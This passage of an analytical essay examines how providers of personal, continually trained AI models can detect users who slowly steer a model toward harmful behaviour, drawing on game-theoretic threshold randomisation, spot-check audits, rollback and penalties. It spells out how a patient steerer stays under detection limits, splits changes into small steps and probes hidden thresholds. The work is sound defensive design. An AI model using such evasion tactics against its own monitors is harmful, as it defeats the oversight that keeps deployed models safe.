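The provider could predict no change, which makes the residual equal to the whole update. The allowance then has to cover everything that honest users change, and a steering user can use all of it. The provider could instead predict each update from the user's past updates. This would reduce residuals for honest users who change steadily, but it would also make a steering user who pushes at a constant rate predictable, so the residuals would shrink towards zero while the model kept moving. A cap avoids the problem because it measures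 distance from a fixed state and needs no prediction.

A plant also produces far more data for setting the limits. A sensor read once a second gives 28,800 readings in eight hours, whereas a personal model updated weekly gives about 50 a year. The provider would therefore have to pool data from many users to estimate ordinary change, and a single d would be too strict for people who change a lot and too loose for everyone else. Setting d separately for each user would let someone who intends to steer the model get a larger allowance by behaving erratically at first.

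The provider has one advantage over a plant operator. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can keep the residuals at zero while driving the plant into any state. A steering user controls all the training data, but the provider holds the model and can measure it directly, so the user cannot falsify the result. That measurement can still miss the behaviour that matters, as a score averaged over 100 questions did in the chat experiments.

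Plant operators also know which states are dangerous. *Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that makes a chemical reactor overflow after 34 hours without setting off any alarm from a chi-squared test. The paper's early-warning system calculates whether an undetected attacker could bring the plant from its present state to an unsafe one. It warns the operator when that becomes likely, without trying to detect the attack itself.

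A provider could use the bounds on undetected movement in the same way. Suppose testing finds no unacceptable behaviour within 10 units of the reference state. With CUSUM, a user can move the model at most 0.2k + 2 units in k updates without an alarm, and this bound reaches 10 units after 40 updates. The provider should then review the model by the fortieth update even if no alarm has sounded. With only a per-update limit of 1 unit, the review would be due after ten updates. The 10-unit limit is hard to establish because a language model has no physical boundary equivalent to a tank's rim.

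## Detection thresholds drawn at random

A user who knows a trigger's limit can stay just inside it. CUSUM and a cap on distance reduce what the user can gain this way, but the bounds on undetected movement still assume that the user knows the limit. A provider could draw the limit at random for each period and keep it hidden. The user would then have to choose between a small change that always passes and a larger one that might trigger a review.

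In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021) calculated how often a defender should use each threshold in a fixed set against an attacker who falsifies sensor readings in an industrial plant. The defender draws a threshold at random at the start of each period. The attacker knows the set and the probability of each threshold, but not which one was drawn, and gains nothing if the detector raises an alarm.

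### A game with two thresholds

Suppose the set contains a strict threshold and a loose one. A small attack gains the attacker 2 and passes under both. A large attack gains the attacker 10 but passes only under the loose threshold. The defender loses 3 per period to false alarms under the strict threshold and 1 under the loose one. The defender's total loss is the loss from false alarms plus the attacker's gain.

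| | Small attack | Large attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | Attacker gains 2, defender pays 5 | Attacker gains 0, defender pays 3 |
| Loose threshold | Attacker gains 2, defender pays 3 | Attacker gains 10, defender pays 11 |

If the defender always uses the strict threshold, the attacker chooses the small attack and the defender loses 5. If the defender always uses the loose threshold, the attacker chooses the large attack and the defender loses 11. Neither policy is stable, because the defender would do better with the loose threshold against small attacks, but the attacker would then switch to large attacks, against which the strict threshold is better.

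The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Here both sides have to choose at random. If the defender uses the strict threshold with probability s, the attacker gains 2 from a small attack and an average of 10(1 − s) from a large one. These gains are equal when s = 0.8. If the attacker chooses the large attack with probability q, the defender loses an average of 3 + 2(1 − q) with the strict threshold and 1 + 2(1 − q) + 10q with the loose one. These losses are equal, at 4.6, when q = 0.2.

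Drawing the threshold at random lowers the total loss by 0.4 compared with always using the strict threshold. The entire reduction comes from false alarms, where the loss falls from 3 to 2.6. The attacker still gains 2 on average, so the random draw limits the harm as much as the strict threshold does, but no more.

### More thresholds and unknown goals

Umsonst and colleagues label each threshold by τ, the average time between false alarms that it produces. A looser threshold has a larger τ. The defender's cost in one period is

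cost = c_F/τ + (the attacker's gain if the attack goes undetected, otherwise 0)

where c_F sets the cost of false alarms. The defender may not know what the attacker wants, so the model allows several types of attacker and gives each a probability π. One type can stand for the absence of an attacker and gain nothing.

Let the thresholds run from τ₁, the strictest, to τ_m, the loosest, and let I_j be the most that an attacker of a given type can gain without an alarm under τ_j. Umsonst and colleagues proved that an equilibrium with random thresholds exists if and only if

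c_F/τ_(m−1) ≤ c_F/τ_m + Σ π·I_m

The sum covers all attacker types. The left side is the loss from false alarms at the second-loosest threshold. The right side is the total loss at the loosest threshold when every attacker exploits it fully. If the right side is smaller, the loosest threshold is the best choice whatever the attackers do, and the defender has no reason to randomize.

In the two-threshold example, the condition holds because 3 is less than 1 + 10. If an attacker is present only with probability π, the condition becomes 3 ≤ 1 + 10π, which holds when π is at least 20%. Below 20%, the defender should always use the loose threshold. Above 20%, the defender should still use the strict threshold 80% of the time, because the odds that leave the attacker indifferent don't depend on how common attackers are.

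This is awkward for personal models, because steering may be rare. If 1 user in 10,000 steers, the harm from a large change has to be at least 10,000 times the harm from the stricter threshold's extra false alarms for randomizing to be worthwhile.

With more thresholds and attacker types, the number of combinations grows quickly. Six thresholds and five types give 7,776 possible combinations of attacks. Umsonst and colleagues avoid listing them by turning the problem into a linear program, a kind of optimization that standard software solves exactly. The defender's part of it is equivalent to choosing the odds p₁, …, p_m that

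minimize Σ p_i·c_F/τ_i + Σ π·u

subject to u ≥ I_j·(p_j + … + p_m) for every attack j and every type

The odds must also add up to 1, and none can be negative. The sum in brackets is the probability that attack j passes, so u is the highest average gain that type of attacker can get. With six thresholds and five types, this part of the program has only 11 unknowns.

When there is one type, a formula gives the answer directly. If τ_i is the strictest threshold in use, attack j should pass with probability I_i/I_j. An attack that gains five times as much if it passes then passes one fifth as often, and every attack from i upwards gains I_i on average. In the two-threshold example, the large attack passes with probability 2/10.

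### The four-tank process

Umsonst and colleagues computed these odds for a simulated four-tank process, a standard test problem in control engineering. The detector used the chi-squared test, and each attack lasted 1,000 steps of half a second. One type of attacker did nothing, and each of the others tried to shift the water level in a different tank. The table shows how often the defender should use each of six thresholds.

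| Average steps between false alarms | All four tanks equally likely targets | Two tanks much likelier than the others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 33.3% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 16.7% |
| 10,000 | 15% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 6.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 33.3% |

When the targets were equally likely, the odds were the same whether the defender expected an attack in 40% of periods or in all of them. In the case with unequally likely targets, the two tanks more likely to be attacked were also the ones where an attacker could gain most, so it was worth using a stricter threshold some of the time.

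With equally likely targets, an attacker can gain on average only half of what the loosest threshold would allow. The random draw raises a false alarm about every 3,750 steps, while a fixed threshold that limited the attacker equally would raise one every 1,000. With two likelier targets, the attacker is limited to a third of the maximum, and false alarms come about every 285 steps instead of every 100.

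These equilibria are calculated on the assumption that attackers know the odds and respond optimally. An attacker who misjudges the odds and makes a large attack would gain no more on average than at equilibrium, because no attack has a higher average gain.

### The speed that no draw catches

The smallest attack in the game sets off no alarm at any threshold. A plant operator may be able to tolerate that attack, but it is all a steering user needs. Suppose a provider draws the limit for each update at random from 0.5, 1 and 2 units. A user who moves the model 0.5 units a week never sets off an alarm, whatever the probability of each limit, and has moved it 25 units after 50 weeks. With random per-update thresholds, a user can therefore steer undetected at a speed equal to the lowest threshold. A fixed limit of 0.5 would allow the same speed but cause more false alarms.

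Drawing the threshold at random is more useful when it applies to cumulative change, because every new draw tests the whole accumulated change, whereas a per-update trigger tests each step only once. Suppose the provider draws a new cap each week on a model's distance from its reference state, and the cap is 5 units with probability 10% and 10 units otherwise. A user can still move the model up to 5 units without raising an alarm, but a model that stays at 8 units has only about a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 weeks without one. The same odds apply to honest users whose models are at 8 units. If reviewers find such a model acceptable, they should move its reference state, or it will return for review every ten weeks on average.

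The provider can also do without a lowest threshold. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, show how to obtain any desired set of detection probabilities from a single random threshold. The defender chooses a probability π(x) for every input x, then draws a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and flags x if π(x) ≥ t. For a personal model, x can be the distance D from the reference state, and π(D) can rise smoothly from zero.

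The steepness of the rise makes a large difference. Suppose every honest model stays 1 unit from its reference state, while a steering user moves their model 0.2 units a week for 50 weeks. Each rule in the table sends 10,000 of 100 million honest models to review every week, a workload that 42 reviewers could handle in the earlier staffing example.

| Weekly chance of review at distance D | Chance at 10 units | Chance of reviewing the steered model within 50 weeks |
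|---|---|---|
| 0.01% × D | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% × D² | 1% | 16% |
| 0.01% × D³ | 10% | 74% |

The invented figures make the steepest rule look better than it would in practice, because real honest users would not all stay at 1 unit. Under that rule, an honest user whose model had settled at 5 units would have a 47% chance of at least one review in the same 50 weeks.

### Attacks that last longer than one period

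Umsonst and colleagues assume that an attack begins and ends between two draws of the threshold. They reason that operators rarely change the threshold, because doing so means reconfiguring the plant, and that some factories work in separate batches. They expect the analysis of longer attacks to be similar, since the draws are independent, but leave the repeated game to future work. The assumption doesn't hold for a patient user, who steers the model over many such periods.

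In the two-threshold example, the user's best choice changes if gains add up over time and an alarm wipes them out by restoring the reference state. A user who has already gained 2 can make another small change and have 4 for certain. A large change would pass only 20% of the time, leaving the user with an average of 0.2 × 12 = 2.4. The gamble gets worse as the user accumulates more. A patient user would therefore choose the small change every time and have 100 after 50 periods, without triggering an alarm.

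The provider could respond by being strict less often, since users with more to lose are easier to deter. Looking only one period ahead, a user who holds X has no reason to go large if

(1 − s)(X + 10) ≤ X + 2

or s ≥ 8/(X + 10). The provider has to be strict 80% of the time when X = 0 but only 8% of the time when X = 90. This would save on false alarms without doing anything about the small changes.

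The calculation changes if an alarm only blocks the latest update. Suppose each randomly drawn threshold applies to four updates. A user can test the threshold with a large change. If it passes, which happens 20% of the time, the user can make three more large changes and gain 40 in total. If it fails, the user makes three small changes and gains 6. The average gain is 12.8, compared with 8 for four small changes. Drawing a new threshold for every update removes this advantage, and doing so is much easier in software than in a plant.

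Umsonst and colleagues acknowledge that their other main assumption, that a detected attacker gains nothing, is strong and mostly favours the defender. Nobody can hold back water that has already overflowed from a tank, but a provider of personal models can come close to meeting the assumption by keeping each flagged update out of use until somebody has reviewed it.

The earlier *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) models attacks that continue until an alarm. The defender loses from damage done before detection, from false alarms and from changing the threshold. The attacker can work out the thresholds and picks the most damaging time to start. In simulations of a water network, thresholds that became stricter at critical times led to smaller losses than the best fixed threshold, so a changing threshold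 can help even when it isn't secret. A provider could similarly tighten its limits when an agent gets access to a user's email or payments. However, the detector in the model eventually notices every attack, whereas a provider's detector would not notice a user who stays below the lowest limit.

More recent work does treat defence as a repeated game. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense*, study strategies that let one player enforce a fixed linear relation between both players' long-run payoffs. They report that such a strategy can perform as well as the standard optimal one with much less computation. Their theory concerns defences with several targets in general and would need adapting to review thresholds and accumulated drift.

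### Randomized operating points in intrusion detection

Lisý, Kessl and Pevný had already studied random thresholds for network intrusion detectors in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (2014). An operating point is a threshold together with its detection rate and false-alarm rate. In their running example, an attacker chooses how many password guesses to make per second. The defender decides how many login attempts per second justify an investigation, knowing that some come from people who have forgotten their passwords.

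This attacker is penalized when caught, such as by having an internet address blocked, unlike the attacker in Umsonst and colleagues' game. A penalty reduces how often the defender needs to be strict. In the two-threshold example, a penalty of P lowers the required share from 80% to 8/(10 + P), so a penalty of 10 would halve it to 40%.

Lisý and colleagues took their detection and false-alarm rates from a real intrusion detection system and calculated the equilibria for 34 detection curves. When both sides chose at the same time, random thresholds reduced the defender's expected loss by 0.5% to 14% compared with the best fixed threshold, averaging 9%. When the defender committed to the odds and disclosed them before the attacker chose, but kept each drawn threshold secret, the reduction was 5% to 20%, averaging 15%. Disclosure helped because the attacker could then settle on the weaker attack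 that the defender wanted to encourage.

In one equilibrium they describe, the attacker used less than half the intensity that the best fixed threshold would have allowed. But the defender achieved this partly by using, 13.5% of the time, a threshold with a false-alarm rate of almost 80%. With 100 million personal models updated weekly, that threshold alone would send nearly 11 million honest updates to review in an average week. How often a provider should use each threshold depends on the cost of a false alarm, and one that relies on human reviewers would have to use such strict thresholds far less often.

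Lisý and colleagues found that a defender can make substantial savings with only two thresholds. They also proved that the exact optimum can require infinitely many, but about 120 guarantee an error below 5% for cost curves shaped like the ones they measured. The detection curves were real, but the attackers were mathematical models, so the savings are predictions about people who respond rationally to the odds.

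### Randomness in systems that learn

In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) randomized the classifier's weights instead of its threshold. In their game, the defender chooses an average and a spread for each weight, and the attacker does the same for changes to malicious items. They trained linear classifiers at the equilibrium of this game and tested them on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files. They let the attacker make increasingly large changes and measured the share of attacks detected at a 1% false-alarm rate.

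Without an attack, the methods did about equally well on digits and spam. As the attacker's changes grew, the new classifier caught more spam and malicious PDFs than an ordinary linear classifier or an earlier game-based one, though it caught slightly fewer malicious PDFs when there was no attack. But another earlier method, which used no randomness, also improved on the ordinary classifier for both spam and PDFs.

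The simulated attackers had perfect knowledge of the classifier they faced, so the results do not measure how much keeping a random draw secret helps. Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the improvement on spam to weights spread more evenly across words, which meant the attacker had to change more words. They leave open how the more even weighting relates to the use of probability distributions.

Later theory supports random decisions more directly. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) consider people who alter their features to get a better result, and prove that the best random classifier is never less accurate than the best fixed one and is sometimes more accurate. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) defines a random threshold by a probability distribution and treats a fixed threshold as the special case with all the probability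 on one value. A defender who can choose any distribution can therefore always match the accuracy of the best fixed threshold.

The closest application to training data is *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019). Its defender removes training points outside a certain radius, and its attacker tries to place harmful points just inside. In equilibrium, the defender has to choose at random between at least two radii, for the same reason that the defender in the two-threshold example can't settle on one threshold. However, the model covers poison added to a single training set, not a long series of updates.

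Two other methods randomize at every step of training, in systems that combine updates from many participants. *MixTailor* (2022) has the server randomly pick one of several robust rules for combining updates, each designed to limit the influence of malicious ones. The attacker may know the list of rules but not which one the server will use next. *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (2024) analyses a similar draw and bounds the error using the average robustness of the rules. The bound requires malicious participants to be fewer than half of those sampled in each round. A personal model has only one participant, so the bound does not apply if that user is steering the model.

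As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have used randomly drawn review thresholds for a language model that learns from one user. A useful test would apply a random threshold to the model's distance from a reference state and let a simulated user who knows the odds keep steering for many periods.

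## Random spot checks and secret review rules

A randomly drawn threshold relies on both chance and secrecy, but a provider can use either one alone. A spot check is a review at a randomly chosen time, whether or not a trigger has fired. It works even on users who know the whole policy, because they can't predict when the next review will come. A secret rule, such as a fixed limit that the provider never publishes, works only until somebody discovers it.

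### The chance of finding a steered model

Let p be the chance that the provider reviews a model after any given update, and let q be the chance that a review recognizes the problem. The chance of catching a steering user within k updates is

1 − (1 − pq)^k

With p = 2% and k = 50, this is about 64% if every review recognizes the problem and 39% if only half do. The average wait for a review is 1/p updates, or 50 here. The table applies the formula to a million models that each get one update a day.

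| Chance of review per update (p) | Reviews per day | Average wait, in updates | Caught within 50 updates, q = 1 | Caught within 50 updates, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 200 | 22% | 12% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 20 | 92% | 72% |

Doing 20,000 reviews a day at ten minutes each would take about 580 full-time reviewers. The 42 reviewers in the earlier staffing example would have only a 0.5% chance of catching a steering user within 50 weekly updates. Spot checks at a useful rate would therefore have to be mostly automated.

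The formula assumes that repeated reviews fail independently. If q is 0.5 because the test suite covers only half of the dangerous behaviours, a second review will miss whatever the first one missed. The chance of catching the user within 50 updates is then 32% instead of 39%, and it can never exceed 50%. A provider can partly avoid this problem by varying the tests between reviews.

Reviewing every fiftieth update would take as much work as randomly checking 2% of updates, but a user who knew the schedule could make the model look acceptable before each review. Random selection prevents this if the provider gives no warning and copies the model as soon as it is selected. Some checks should also fall on random dates, whether or not the model has been updated, because a user who has finished steering could stop updating it and never be checked again.

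Users who know p can lower their risk only by making fewer, larger updates, which a per-update trigger can catch. Making ten updates would cut the risk from 64% to 18%, but moving a model 45 units in ten updates takes steps of 4.5 units, and a trigger with a limit of 1 would catch the first step.

### Why each check has to cover the whole model

A spot check of only the latest update has the same weakness as a per-update trigger. If a reviewer had a 1% chance of objecting to a single step of 0.9 units, checking 2% of updates would catch only about 1% of steering users within 50 updates. The reviewer instead has to compare the whole model, including its memory and saved conversations, with the reference state.

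Even then, q starts low, because a reviewer has little to find in a model that has barely changed. If q rises evenly from 2% at the first update to 100% at the fiftieth, the chance of catching the user is about 40%, compared with 64% if q is 100% throughout.

Splitting up a change can also pay when the chance of detection depends on its size. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study a firm, such as a lender, that scores applicants and also decides how often to verify each kind of claim. They prove that if larger fakes are easier to detect, an applicant can sometimes do better by spreading a fake over several claims than by putting it all into one. In one of their simulations, the chance of detecting a fake of size γ is

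p·(1 − e^(−(βγ)²))

where p is the highest possible chance and β is the sensitivity of the check. With p = 1 and β = 1, the firm detects a single fake of size 1 with a probability of 63%. Ten separate fakes of size 0.1 give it only a 9.5% chance of detecting any of them. The same arithmetic would apply to a change spread over ten updates if each check saw only one update.

### What rollback and penalties add

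Rolling the model back to its reference state after a failed check undoes all of a steering user's changes since the last review, whereas blocking the latest update would stop only one step. But rollback alone does little to restrain a user who starts again. With perfect reviews at p = 2% and steps of 0.9 units, the model would still be about 44 units from its reference state on average, and more than 10 units away 78% of the time. A cap on distance limits steady movement much better, but spot checks can find harmful changes that the distance measure misses.

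A penalty can discourage people from trying to cheat at all. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, worked out when audits make honesty the best choice. In their setting, an agency gives a resource, such as housing support, to people whose score passes a threshold. The score combines official records with information people report themselves, such as their history of drug use. The agency announces its audit policy in advance and can audit only a limited number of people. Anyone it catches lying gets nothing and pays a fine.

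Let the resource be worth 1 to each person, let a be the chance of an audit, and let c be the fine. A person who needs to lie to pass the threshold gains on average

(1 − a) − c·a = 1 − (1 + c)·a

Honesty is therefore the best choice once (1 + c)·a reaches 1. The agency would have to audit everyone whose claim could be false if there were no fine, but only a quarter of them with a fine of three times the resource's value.

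For a user steering a model, the audit chance corresponds to the chance of being caught before the steering is complete. If that chance is 64%, the penalty has to be at least 0.57 times what the user hopes to gain. At 39% it has to be about 1.5 times the gain, and at 0.5% about 200 times. A provider can delete a personal model or close an account, but a penalty 200 times the gain is hardly realistic. The true requirement is higher than these figures because the user benefits from the altered model until the provider catches them. However, rollback also removes any ordinary personalization since the last review, which works like a small fine.

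Unlike the agency's audit, which shows whether somebody lied, a review of a personal model cannot establish intent. A penalty would therefore also fall on honest users whose agents had become unsafe. Rollback is easier to justify because reviewers can correct the model without accusing its owner.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti similarly find that an applicant stops faking a claim when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught at least equals the saving from faking. In their example, earning a credential costs an applicant 0.6, overstating assets costs 0.2, and being caught instead of accepted costs 2. Faking saves 0.4, so a 20% chance of detection is just enough to deter it. At 5%, faking costs 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 in total, so the applicant fakes. At 40%, it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

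Only the chance of a check multiplied by the size of the penalty matters to the applicant, so a firm can make up for fewer checks with a harsher penalty. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers the harshest penalty allowed and the fewest checks, while a planner who counts that harm chooses milder penalties and more checks. A provider of personal models could also be tempted to check rarely and punish harshly, since closing accounts costs it less than careful reviews.

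### How hard the best policy is to compute

Estornell and colleagues proved that when everyone above the threshold gets the resource, the agency's best policy is to audit all suspicious reports with equal probability. A report is suspicious if the person could have gained by lying. If the agency audited some false claims less often than others, people would choose those claims. Similarly, a provider that spot-checked only its heaviest users would give users who are steering their models a reason to look like light users.

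Deciding which reports are suspicious can be the difficult part. An official record may prove that a claim is true, so auditing it would waste effort. But when many facts depend on one another, working out whether a person could have been lying can be as hard as solving a complicated logic puzzle. This makes computing the best policy NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. If the agency can quickly identify the claims that must be true, it can also compute the policy quickly. For a provider, the equivalent step may be easy, because a model identical to its reference state needs no further review.

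Checking whether the best policy actually makes people honest is thought to be harder still. Even with only two people, the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in a class of counting problems called #P. But the agency can estimate the answer by simulation, and can calculate it exactly for some common scoring rules if the facts about people follow well-behaved distributions. The theory also assumes that lying has no downside unless an audit exposes it, and that the agency knows how true characteristics are distributed.

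Without audits, a fixed scoring rule keeps people honest only if it ignores everything they report about themselves. Similarly, a provider that never reviewed its personal models could be certain of preventing steering only if it stopped learning from users.

Checks are also harder to plan when cheats have several routes to the same goal. A person who can fake either of two claims stops only when the firm checks both often enough. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that choosing which combinations to check is NP-hard under a fixed limit on total inspection. If the firm pays for each inspection and has no fixed limit, it can compute the best policy efficiently. A user can also steer a personal model by several routes, including its weights, its written memory and its saved conversations. Reviewing them all together avoids having to choose which to check.

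### The case for and against secrecy

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing rule in computer security, a defence must not depend on keeping its workings secret. Kloft and Laskov follow this rule by assuming the attacker knows the detector's current centre, since anyone who can observe the same network traffic can train nearly the same detector.

The principle does allow secrets that are easy to replace. A cipher's design is public but its key is secret, and anyone whose key leaks can generate a new one. The time of the next spot check is like a key, because knowing when the last check took place doesn't help anyone predict the next one. A fixed hidden limit is more like part of the design, and a single employee could reveal it to everyone.

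The argument for hiding the limit anyway is that users then have to risk alarms to find it. If the limit lies somewhere between 0 and 16 units, five well-chosen yes-or-no observations can narrow it to half a unit, but each has about an even chance of setting off an alarm. Rolling the model back after each alarm slows the search, and a silent review may leave the user unsure whether an alarm occurred. However, users can share what they learn, so only the first few may have to go through this search. Secrecy can delay users' discovery of the limit, but the provider should set a limit that it could tolerate them knowing.

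Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that, in their model, hidden audits deter no more cheating than announced ones with the same expected inspection cost. People in the model respond to the audit rate they expect, which is never higher than the true rate. Secrecy could help if people fear unknown odds more than known ones, or if they influence one another's beliefs, but the model leaves out both possibilities. People who overestimate the rate would also cheat less, but a provider could not count on them to keep overestimating it for years.

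### Reverse engineering a random rule

An opponent can sometimes work out a hidden rule from its decisions alone. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a given type of decision rule, an opponent who sees enough of the rule's decisions can efficiently copy it as closely as they like.

Switching between rules at random makes the copy less accurate. Suppose the defender uses one rule with probability w and another with probability 1 − w, and the two disagree on a fraction Δ of all inputs. The opponent's best copy then has an error rate of

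Δ·min(w, 1 − w)

This is largest when w = 0.5. If the rules disagree on 10% of inputs, the best copy is then wrong 5% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li tested the idea on Enron emails with spam filters trained on separate sets of features. Random switching made copying less accurate, but the advantage faded as the defender trained on more data, probably because the two filters became more alike.

Vorobeychik and Li found that against a targeted attack, in which the opponent needs one particular input to get through, the defender should use both rules equally often, even if one is less accurate. An opponent who defeats one rule then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. In the example, that is 95%, compared with 100% against a single known rule. The benefit is smaller when both rules are accurate. If each is wrong on 2% of inputs, they can disagree on at most 4%, so the attack succeeds at least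 98% of the time.

Against indiscriminate attacks, such as mass spam, the defender usually does best to use the more accurate rule every time. Switching between rules at random does little against an opponent who isn't aiming at one particular input. One exception is when the more accurate rule is also much easier to manipulate.

Steering is closer to a targeted attack, since the user wants particular behaviour from one model. A provider that can run only one of two test suites per review should therefore pick one at random with equal odds, using suites with different blind spots. Running both would be safer. In the 10% example, an attack designed to pass one suite would pass both only 90% of the time, although honest users would then face false alarms from both. Neither approach catches behaviour that both suites miss. The analysis covers only a single attack, so it doesn't show how well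 switching works over a year of updates.

### Evidence from tax offices and road checks

Tax authorities have long had to decide whether to reveal what leads to an audit. In Spain, a special unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue, and firms know the limit. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that firms cluster just below it to avoid stricter enforcement. In an earlier version, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimated that these firms reduced their reported revenue by €101,000 on average, or 1.7%.

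Evidence from Italy, however, suggests that disclosing review rules can work better than keeping them secret. The Italian tax authority told small firms and self-employed people that their audit risk would drop if they declared revenue above a threshold calculated for each of them. In *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) analysed more than 26 million of these taxpayers' files from 2007 to 2016 and estimated that disclosing the thresholds raised declared revenue by 6.3% to 7.7% on average compared with keeping them secret. They used a model, not an experiment, to estimate what taxpayers would have declared if the thresholds had been secret.

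In both countries, firms moved to the side of the threshold with less scrutiny, declaring less in Spain and more in Italy. Publishing a limit on a personal model's distance from its reference state would similarly lead users who steer their models to stop just inside it. That would do little harm if every model inside the limit were acceptable, and honest users would know how to avoid a review. But if some of those models were dangerous, publishing the limit would help users reach them.

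A randomized trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan tested unpredictable checks more directly. Police set up checkpoints for drunk drivers, either always at the best location or rotating among three. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports that rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, gives those figures for both strategies combined and reports reductions of 29% and 30% for rotating checkpoints alone. It also reports that fixed checkpoints did not work.

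Drivers learned where the checkpoints were and adapted. According to the trial's registry entry by Banerjee (2017), the best policy would place half of the checks on roads where the police expected less drunk driving. A provider could likewise reserve some of its reviews for models that look safe. J-PAL reports that daytime accidents rose by nearly 10% around surprise checkpoints, probably because some people started drinking earlier in the day. Users who steer their models might similarly shift their steering to whatever the spot checks don't cover.

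Purely random checks are not always the most effective. *Who is Audited?* (Kamijo, Uemura and Masuda, 2019) found in a laboratory tax experiment that always auditing whoever reported the lowest income increased honesty significantly more than a cut-off rule did, and that its advantage over random audits was even larger. A similar policy for personal models would review those that had moved farthest in each period. Users would have no fixed limit to discover, because whether a model was reviewed would depend on what other users did.

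The value of such a ranking depends on the quality of the measure behind it. *A competitive audit selection mechanism with incomplete information* (2025) reports another laboratory experiment, in which choosing targets by comparing people could reduce compliance and increase inequality when the authority had no unbiased indicator. Distance from a reference state is also a biased indicator of danger, since some honest users change much more than others. This is a reason to combine targeted reviews with some purely random ones.

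### Objections from honest users

Spot checks fall almost entirely on honest users. With daily updates and p = 2%, each user's model would be reviewed about seven times a year. If the reviewers were human, strangers would repeatedly read notes about the health, family and work of users who had done nothing to invite suspicion.

Automated tests reduce this intrusion, and a provider could let people see private notes only after a test has found a problem. Tests that don't use the notes will miss more, but the provider can make up for this by testing more often. Doubling the share of updates tested (p) offsets halving the share of problems each test detects (q), because pq stays the same. For example, a test that detects half of all problems, run after 4% of updates, catches as many steering users within 50 updates as a perfect review run after 2%. This works only if each test has an independent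 chance of finding what earlier tests missed.

More checking can do harm, even when it's free for the provider. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti consider audits that sometimes wrongly flag honest applicants. Suppose acceptance is worth 1, faking lowers the payoff by 0.2, and being flagged instead of accepted lowers it by 20. Suppose also that audits catch a cheat with probability p and wrongly flag an honest applicant with probability 0.1p. By their formulas, cheating is no longer worthwhile once p reaches 4%. Beyond that point, further audits only harm honest applicants, who stop applying when p exceeds 50%. For personal models, the equivalent would be users turning off personalization because they fear a false accusation.

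A random check is at least easy to explain, because the provider can truthfully tell users they were selected at random. A review under a secret rule is harder to accept, because honest users can't stay within a limit they have never seen and have little to base an appeal on if they think the provider has made a mistake. Secrecy can also hide unfairness. For example, a limit on the Harm Score for agent memories would be stricter in some languages than in others, and nobody outside the company could easily discover this if the limit were secret.

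*Can transparency hurt?* (Tan and Yim, 2011) describes a partial compromise at the US Internal Revenue Service, which publishes the audit rate for each income class but resists demands to explain which circumstances make an audit more likely. A provider of personal models could disclose more, including what reviewers look for, how often spot checks happen, what follows a failed review and how to appeal. It would need to keep only the random draws and the current test questions secret, and it could replace both if they leaked.
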